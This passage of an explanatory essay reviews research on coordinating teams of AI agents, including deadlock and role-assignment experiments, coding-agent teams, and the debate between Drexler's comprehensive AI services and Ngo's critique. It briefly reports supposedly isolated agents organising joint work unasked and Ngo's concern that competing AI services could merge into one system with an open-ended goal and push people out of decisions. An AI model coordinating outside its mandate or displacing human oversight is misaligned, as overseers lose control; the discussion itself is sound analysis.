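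The researchers then added one instruction for each stage, such as requiring agents to say where each fact came from. This recovered about 38 per cent of the loss, plus or minus 14 percentage points. Conversations became shorter on average, though individual messages became longer. Capable people have similar habits, such as reading back a phone number, and adopting them doesn't take exceptional intelligence.

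Pairs of different models scored higher than the average of what each model scored with a copy of itself. With copies of themselves, GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35 and GPT-5 scored 0.93. Together they scored 0.76 when GPT-4.1 nano spoke first and 0.71 when GPT-5 did. A strong partner can evidently make up for some of a weak one's mistakes, though only three such combinations were tested.

These are artificial puzzles for two agents, and a conversation among six would add problems such as deciding who speaks next. The tax also doesn't reflect the reasons for splitting work. If one agent can see the whole problem, it should usually solve it alone. Teams are useful when the job is too large or too slow for one agent, or when different owners won't share their data.

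### Comparing ways to organise a team

With more than two agents, someone has to decide how they divide the work. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compares four main arrangements. It reports 25,000 runs, although its table adds up to about 20,800. The agents worked on invented business tasks, such as planning a company's move to a new security system, and another language model graded the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

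| Arrangement | How the agents choose roles | 8 agents, GPT-4.1 mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Each sees the finished work of those before it, then picks a role or opts out | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles and the others work in parallel | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Announcements | All announce a role, then make a final choice | 0.51 | Not reported |
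| Independent choice | All choose at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.50 | Not reported |

Agents that chose at the same time tended to duplicate one another's roles, like the agents who all reach left. Having them choose in a fixed order prevents this, and setting up that order takes no intelligence. Dochkina also tested DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 and found that a fixed order had the same advantage over a coordinator.

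The fixed order also gave later agents more information, because they could read everything the earlier ones had written. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a proof by Ao and colleagues that an experiment can't separate the effect of an arrangement from the effect of information if both change together. The last agent may simply have had the most material to build on. Running 16 agents one after another in a fixed order also takes far longer than running them in parallel.

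Dochkina separately compared agents that chose their own roles with agents given fixed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher with free choice (0.594) than with fixed roles (0.574), while GLM-5 scored lower (0.519 against 0.574). She concludes that weaker models need more structure. That is plausible, but the differences are small, and how the models ranked depended heavily on the set-up. In one structured arrangement, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.97 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.69, which is hard to explain by capability.

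Adding agents didn't help much either. On the easiest tasks, the score was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256. About 45 per cent of the 256 agents opted out.

Small differences like these may be due to chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) compares two ways for agents to warn each other about failed attempts, using 100 customer-service tasks and the model Claude Haiku 4.5. On the first attempt at each task, the agents had no warnings to share yet, so all the arrangements were effectively the same system and any difference between them was noise.

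The noise was large. In one set of runs, one arrangement succeeded on 27 tasks where the other failed, and failed on 9 where the other succeeded, a lead of 18 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the runs, the same arrangement was 3 points behind. For seven of ten recently published coordination designs, the reported gains were smaller than the noise the researchers measured. Those gains may still be real, because the amount of noise depends on the model and the tasks, and the designs were tested with different ones. But a lead of five or ten points from a single set of runs is weak evidence. Gemini's fall from 90 per cent deadlock to zero is much too large to dismiss as noise.

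### Teams of coding agents

Software projects test coordination on real work, since two changes to a program can each be correct and still fail together. Mert Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 records of agent teams working on coding, mathematics and general tasks, and found 14 types of failure in three groups. The groups were problems in the design of the system, such as unclear roles; misalignment between agents, such as conflicting goals or different beliefs about what had already happened; and poor checking of the results.

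Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute 79 per cent of the failures to problems with specification and coordination, while Kaliyev and Maryanskyy attribute 37 per cent to breakdowns between agents. The larger figure includes mistakes people made in designing the system, before any agent sent a message.

*CooperBench* (2026) gave pairs of coding agents more than 600 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. On average, the pairs succeeded about 30 per cent less often than one agent that added both features. Their messages were often vague, late or wrong. Even when messages were clear, agents sometimes broke their promises or misjudged what their partner would do.

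Larger teams have had almost the same problem as the one with the shared tools. In January 2026 the software company Cursor reported that it had let agents of equal rank claim tasks by placing locks on a shared file. Some agents held a lock for too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Without locks, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The company had more success when some agents planned the work and others carried out single tasks without having to coordinate with one another.

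A month later, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Each agent claimed a task by saving a small text file, and ordinary version-control software rejected a second claim to the same task. This worked while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass. When the agents moved on to compiling Linux, a single huge program, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes.

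Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of Linux and giving the new one a different random selection of files each time, so that the agents ran into different bugs. This worked because a person had noticed the dependency and removed most of it, not because the agents became better at coordinating. The final compiler had about 100,000 lines, cost about $20,000 to produce, and could build Linux.

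The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is a larger success. About 50 agent workflows carried it out in July 2026, guided by tests and human supervision. Porting suits this approach because a working version of the program already exists. Agents that disagree about what a function should do can look at the old code, and each can run tests to check that its part still behaves the same way, without negotiating. Supervisors can then concentrate on questions that can't be settled by testing, such as which parts to port first. Anthropic, which sells coding agents, has owned Bun since late 2025, so it had an interest in the port's success.

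The pairs in *CooperBench* had no such common reference for how their two new features should fit together. That may explain more of the difference than the number of agents or the model's ability does, though nobody has run both kinds of project under the same conditions.

### Capability or protocol?

One reading of these experiments is that coordinating hurts performance less as models improve. The collaboration tax fits this reading, since GPT-5 lost only about six points while weak models' success fell by half. Capable agents may even coordinate when nobody wants them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had organised joint work unasked.

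On the other reading, the protocol matters more than the model. Adding one paragraph took Gemini 2.5 Flash from almost constant deadlock to none. In Dochkina's experiment, GLM-5 working in a fixed order scored 0.80, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 under a coordinator scored 0.77, so the better protocol more than made up for the weaker model.

However, the two sets of experiments vary different things. The ring of tools is a small problem with a known solution, which an agent only has to follow once it has been told. In the split puzzles, the agents have to discover what their partner knows, and no rule can tell them in advance which question to ask. General rules of conversation still recovered over a third of the loss, but most of it remained. So the protocol probably matters most where a designer can foresee the conflicts, and capability where the agents have to find out for themselves how their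 tasks depend on each other.

A better test would run weak and strong models under the same set of protocols, with the same information and enough repetitions to rule out chance. Hasan and BusiReddyGari have published software that could do this for the shared tools. If weak models needed a rule to avoid deadlock and strong models did not, greater capability would substitute for the rule, and designers could leave out some rules as models improved.

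Agents built on strong models would still benefit from agreed rules. Three rounds of discussion freed Gemini's agents from deadlock, but took several times as many model calls as a numbering rule that anyone can write down once. A capable agent may therefore be most useful for writing the protocol, as in Bollig and colleagues' system, where a language model plans the work and a compiler ensures that no agent waits for a message that never comes. However, if the model misunderstands the task, the agents will produce the wrong result even though they exchange every message in the right order.

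## Many narrow services or one general system

A protocol can keep agents from interfering with one another, but someone or something must first decide which agents a new job needs and what each should do. If only a general intelligence can make that decision, a collection of narrow services will always need one, human or artificial. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that services could make that decision too.

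### General ability without a general agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed thinking about advanced AI in terms of services, rejecting the common picture of a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, with limits on its result, resources and time. A translation program, for example, takes in one text, returns another and stops. It may need to know a lot of chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook, but it doesn't need to make plans about the wider world.

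Drexler called the collection comprehensive AI services. Suppose a hospital wants a program that predicts which patients will miss appointments. One service discusses the request with the staff and another proposes designs. Others build the program, test it, look for flaws and collect feedback once it is running. Drexler treated general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so a collection that could meet any request like this would have general intelligence even if no single service did. He described this ability as "not itself a thing or an agent, but a pool of functionality".

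Drexler applied the same idea to goals as large as curing cancer. Medical research includes modelling cells, running experiments, allocating funding and treating patients, which each draw on different knowledge. He found it hard to imagine developers treating all of this as one task for one system to learn.

Planning would be another service. Drexler expected machines to take over decisions that people make too slowly, such as when to launch a defensive missile. Speed matters less in long-term strategy, and a system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. He wanted such a system to let people weigh the costs, benefits and risks against each other. Suppose a town asks for flood defence plans. Plan A costs $80 million and protects 900 homes, plan B costs $50 million and protects 600, and plan C costs $60 million and protects 500.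 The system can discard C, because B is cheaper and protects more homes. It leaves the town council to decide whether protecting 300 more homes under plan A is worth another $30 million.

### Who joins the services together?

Drexler wrote that complex services come from combinations of specialised providers, "some of which provide the service of aggregating and coordinating other service providers". He compared this to a company, where the manager of a chemical plant needs only some of what the chemists and accountants know. He also cited a translation program in which one component sent pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. During training, the networks specialised in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them roles.

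He also sketched how a program might find the right service for a task. It describes every task and every service by a list of numbers, called a vector, and looks for services whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the task's. The usual measure for a task $t$ and a service $s$ is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{t\cdot s}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the directions are the same and close to 0 when the two are unrelated. Search software could already find the 100 nearest of more than 10 million vectors within milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the program passes the task to a service that trains new services, and if that fails, to a slower and more expensive one that does AI research.

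This kind of search can find the services a job needs without finding how to combine them. Suppose each vector has just two numbers, the first for language and the second for vision. A translator is (1, 0), a program that reads text in photographs is (0, 1), and a tourist's request to translate a photographed menu is (1, 1). The request has a similarity of 0.71 with each service. Neither service can do the job alone, and the numbers don't show that the text reader has to go first. Real vectors hold far more information, and a designer can easily fix the order for menus. But for a job nobody has seen before, something has to work out the order, what each service should pass on, and whether the final result is what the client wanted.

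Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, thought this would be difficult. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argued that combining modules to perform well on new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. The services view then seems to be circular:

1. A collection of services is general only if it can handle new kinds of task.
2. To handle one, it has to choose services, arrange them and build any that are missing.
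3. Something in the collection has to do this work.
4. If that something can do it for every new kind of task, it already has the general ability that the collection was supposed to explain. If it can't, the collection isn't general.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because the "something" could be many components working together. Each logic gate in a computer performs one fixed operation, yet together the gates can run any program that fits in the computer's memory. Ngo expected Drexler to reply similarly that the coordinator would itself consist of limited services. He thought their real disagreement would then be about how well such a coordinator could compete with an undivided one.

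The comparison with a computer also supports the critics' case. A computer can take on a new task only after someone has written a program for it, and writing that program may require general intelligence. Drexler specified that a complete collection of services would include one that coordinates the others, and he said that "comprehensive" meant effectively the same as "general". That makes the collection general by definition, but it doesn't show that anyone could build one from narrow services.

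Drexler replied, fairly, that people who preferred a single general agent had the same thing to explain. An agent that can do any job must also divide the job up, find the relevant knowledge and combine the results. Putting this work inside one system hides it without making it easier. So the circularity is a gap in the services view, but not evidence that a single agent would be easier to build.

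### Would a single agent win?

Even if services could do everything, a single agent might do it better. Ngo gave the example of writing his own essay, for which he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that came from conversations and reading and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. He accepted that a general system might have parts, but he objected to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each part does. Systems trained as a whole had already outperformed systems that people had divided into steps.

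DiDi's taxi dispatcher supports Ngo on this point, since it improved when a single network replaced the separate steps of prediction, scoring and matching. But that network still only pairs passengers with drivers. Combining the steps of one job can help without making the system more general, and it doesn't follow that the same system should also handle unrelated work such as payroll.

Ngo also argued that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar abilities, building those abilities once, in a system that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, would be more efficient. Splitting work between agents also has a drawback, as the experiments with pairs of models on divided puzzles showed.

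Drexler favours specialised services partly for efficiency, since merging the daily work of organic chemistry and customer relations would gain little. He also favours them for safety, because developers can test a stable component separately, reuse it once they trust it, and use an independently built component to criticise its work. Ngo replied that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure that it is safe by itself, while weaker services are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent.

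Competition could also push people out of the decisions that Drexler wanted them to keep. Ngo pointed out that a company has no reason to employ a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's way of carrying it out. The separate programs might then merge into a single system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

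In his report, Drexler expected senior people to keep their authority, because the risks of giving up control grow and the benefits shrink as decisions become more important. He added that a hurried leader could pick from a list of good options on instinct, or approve in advance a strategy that included very fast responses, as American nuclear plans do.

This is plausible for a town that chooses a flood defence once in twenty years. It is less plausible when people make many small decisions, as at the software company where human review became less common when AI helped double each developer's output. A person who chooses from a list also depends on whoever wrote it, and can't pick an option that was left out. Drexler's remedy was to have systems propose competing plans and criticise each other's, and to avoid training advisers to get their advice accepted. He acknowledged that competition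 might still favour systems whose advice is appealing but bad.

### Narrow jobs for general models

When Drexler wrote his report, AI products were mostly specialised, and he expected different services to run on substantially different systems. Since then, developers have increasingly adapted one large model to many jobs, because so much of the cost of training can be shared. Suppose it costs $s$ to train a model from scratch for one job, $F$ to train a general-purpose model, and $a$ to adapt that model to each job. For $n$ jobs, the general-purpose route is cheaper when

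$$F+na<ns, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n>\frac{F}{s-a}.$$

If training a separate model for each job cost $10 million, training a general model cost $1 billion and adapting it to each job cost $100,000 (all invented figures), the general model would be cheaper overall from the 102nd job onwards. Each further job would then cost a hundredth as much as training a separate model. Automation may therefore reach many jobs at almost the same time, instead of spreading gradually from one to the next. Specialised models can still be much cheaper to run, because a model that only translates, for example, can be smaller.

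Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he accepted that a single general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build, though he didn't think it settled the matter. He still believed developers should give models limited roles within a visible structure, and argued that general ability makes this easier because a general model can take on a specialised role with little extra training.

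His argument now depends on the difference between a narrow job and a narrow system. DiDi's dispatcher is a narrow system with built-in limits. A general-purpose model that checks invoices has a narrow job, limited by its instructions, tools and permissions. A new instruction can give it a different job in seconds. That makes coordination easier when something unexpected happens, but it also makes the model harder to rely on, since a mistake or a malicious message might take it outside its role.

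Drexler had partly anticipated this in 2019. He allowed that a service could have broad knowledge of the world while doing only one task, such as translation. But he expected optimisation to remove abilities that a service didn't need, because using them would waste resources. A company that rents a general model gets all its abilities whether it needs them or not.

Sharing a model also makes it harder to get independent criticism. A service that writes a plan and one that checks it may have the same weaknesses, like Anthropic's shopkeeper agent and its boss. Drexler thought developers could make models more diverse through different training and instructions, but different instructions alone may not remove a weakness that comes from the shared model.

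So the success of a team of language models with narrow roles is weak evidence that narrow systems could have done the same task. Testing that would mean replacing each model with a program that can only perform that model's role.

### A market of limited agents

Some researchers argue that coordination could produce general intelligence instead of depending on it. In December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues argued that general ability might first appear in a group of agents that individually lack it, a possibility they called "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It resembles Drexler's collection of services, but nobody needs to have planned the whole.

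In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a group of agents that organises itself through a market, an idea they took from Friedrich Hayek. Eric Baum had earlier built a similar market of simple rules, each with a fixed condition and a fixed action. Qi and colleagues replaced the rules with language-model agents. Each agent has one instruction for when to offer to act, another for what to do, a fixed bid and some virtual money.

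At each step, every agent looks at the work so far and decides whether its condition applies. The highest bidder among those that offer to act gets to do so. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the "house" if it acts first, and collects any reward its action earns. Suppose a planner bids 3, an executor bids 5 and a verifier bids 6, and they act in that order. A correct final answer earns a reward of 10.

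| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 3 to the house | 5 from the executor | 2 |
| Executor | 5 to the planner | 6 from the verifier | 1 |
| Verifier | 6 to the executor | 10 as the reward | 4 |

If the answer is wrong, there is no reward and the verifier loses 6, while the planner and executor still make a profit. Repeated losses bankrupt the verifier. If its replacement offers to act only when the work looks sound, an executor that does bad work will pay 5 and receive nothing. Over many tasks, the loss therefore passes back along the chain without a central judge deciding who was at fault.

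Every agent pays rent between tasks, and any agent whose balance falls below zero leaves the group. The system adds variations on the richest agents and corrected versions of the bankrupt ones. The first time a newcomer offers to act, it bids slightly more than any rival, so it always gets at least one trial. Before the final test, the researchers freeze the group and switch off payments.

The researchers deliberately restricted the agents. In mathematics, each could write only about 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) at a time. In finance, each could use just one of four tools. The researchers compared groups of these agents with unrestricted "complete" agents and with other methods.

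| Task | Market of restricted agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9% for a complete agent |
| Finance questions | 60.0% | 45.0% for a complete agent, 50.0% for agents that improve by sharing experience |
| Open-ended science questions | 8.5% on average, 20.0% in the best run | 1.8% on average and 5.0% in the best run for agents that share experience |
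| Chip design (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for a complete agent, 80.2 for a specialised program |
| Cost of moving data (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 in the best run | 930 for a program that evolves code |

The mathematics group improved a great deal from its starting score of 15.9 per cent, but the headline claim that it beat the complete agent is based on its best run. Its average score was eight points below the complete agent's officially published score. The gains in finance, science and data transfer look stronger. In finance and chip design, though, the market had learned from earlier examples and the complete agent had not. The fairer comparison is with methods that also learn, and the market beat these too.

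Changing the rent or the rewards lowered the average in mathematics to between 39.0 and 41.8 per cent. That suggests the settings matter, though the differences are only two to five points.

The experiment is weak evidence for patchwork AGI because the agents in each group are all the same general-purpose model with different instructions, so the market restored abilities that the researchers had taken away. Each of the five fields also had its own group, with starting roles that people had chosen for that field. Success in all five doesn't show that one group could handle five kinds of work, or a sixth that nobody had prepared it for. A better test would train a group on some fields, give it an unfamiliar one, and compare it with a single agent that used the same amount of computing.

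The result is more useful as a partial answer to the circularity objection. No coordinator chose the order of work in these groups. The auction only compares numbers and moves money, which a very simple program can do. But other parts of the system now need some of the intelligence a coordinator would have needed. Each agent has to recognise when it can help, and something has to write sensible instructions for new agents. The market also needs a reward, so somebody has to know what a good answer is. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from the researchers' own Kempner Institute, draws the suitably modest conclusion that better rules for coordinating models may add to what stronger models can do.

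### Three versions of the claim

A narrow program can solve some coordination problems. For example, a program that sorts two lists can clear Vernon Smith's market. The claim that coordination needs general intelligence is therefore false if it means that every coordination problem does. Many problems that took great ingenuity to solve need only a narrow program once somebody has found the method.

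They may instead mean that a whole list of problems needs it. Suppose a company has 20 kinds of coordination problem and a narrow program for each. It also needs a program to recognise which kind it is facing, but that program can be narrow too if the list is fixed. The list becomes harder to manage if problems combine. Choosing three of the 20 programs and putting them in order gives 6,840 possible sequences, and with 1,000 programs there are nearly a billion. Writing and testing them all by hand would take too much work, but that doesn't prove that any program on the list has to be general.

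The strongest version concerns any new problem that may arise. It differs from the first in the order of two phrases. If $P$ stands for a problem and $S$ for a system, then

$$\forall P\ \exists S\ (S\text{ solves }P)\quad\text{does not imply}\quad\exists S\ \forall P\ (S\text{ solves }P).$$

Every problem may have a system that suits it without any one system suiting them all. The successes of narrow software are evidence only that suitable systems exist for problems somebody has already studied. When a new problem appears, someone or something still has to find the right system for it.

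This version is close to true by definition, since general intelligence means being able to handle new kinds of problems. "Any" is too strong, because no system can do what a theorem rules out, and capable people fail at many other problems. A system could also be good at new coordination problems but poor at other tasks, such as proving theorems. But coordination draws on a lot of other knowledge. For example, a coordinator has to understand something of both a chemist's plan and a lawyer's to see that they conflict.

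The boundary between the versions also depends on how people describe a problem. Dispatching taxis is one fixed problem only while the traffic lights are working. Ngo similarly objected that the word "service" might be as vague as "general intelligence" when applied to much more powerful AI.

Drexler can accept the strongest version and keep his case if it applies to the whole arrangement, including the people in it. He has to deny that any one component needs all of the ability or open-ended goals of its own. A model can be general without having such goals, so it can still do a limited job and stop. But now that so many services run on general-purpose models, the services view is more a proposal for organising general systems, with limited jobs, independent checks and people choosing the goals, than an argument that narrow systems are enough.

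People can also supply the generality that narrow services lack, if new problems are rare enough. Suppose a collection of services handles 10,000 jobs a day, 1 per cent of them are of a new kind, and a person needs half an hour to work out how to arrange the services for each new job. That is 50 hours of work a day, which takes seven people working eight hours each. If cheaper AI raises the number of jobs to 100,000 a day, the company needs 63 people. But if the services also learn from past exceptions and the share of new problems falls to 0.1 per cent, seven are still enough. A company could measure this share by counting how often somebody has to step in and rearrange its services.
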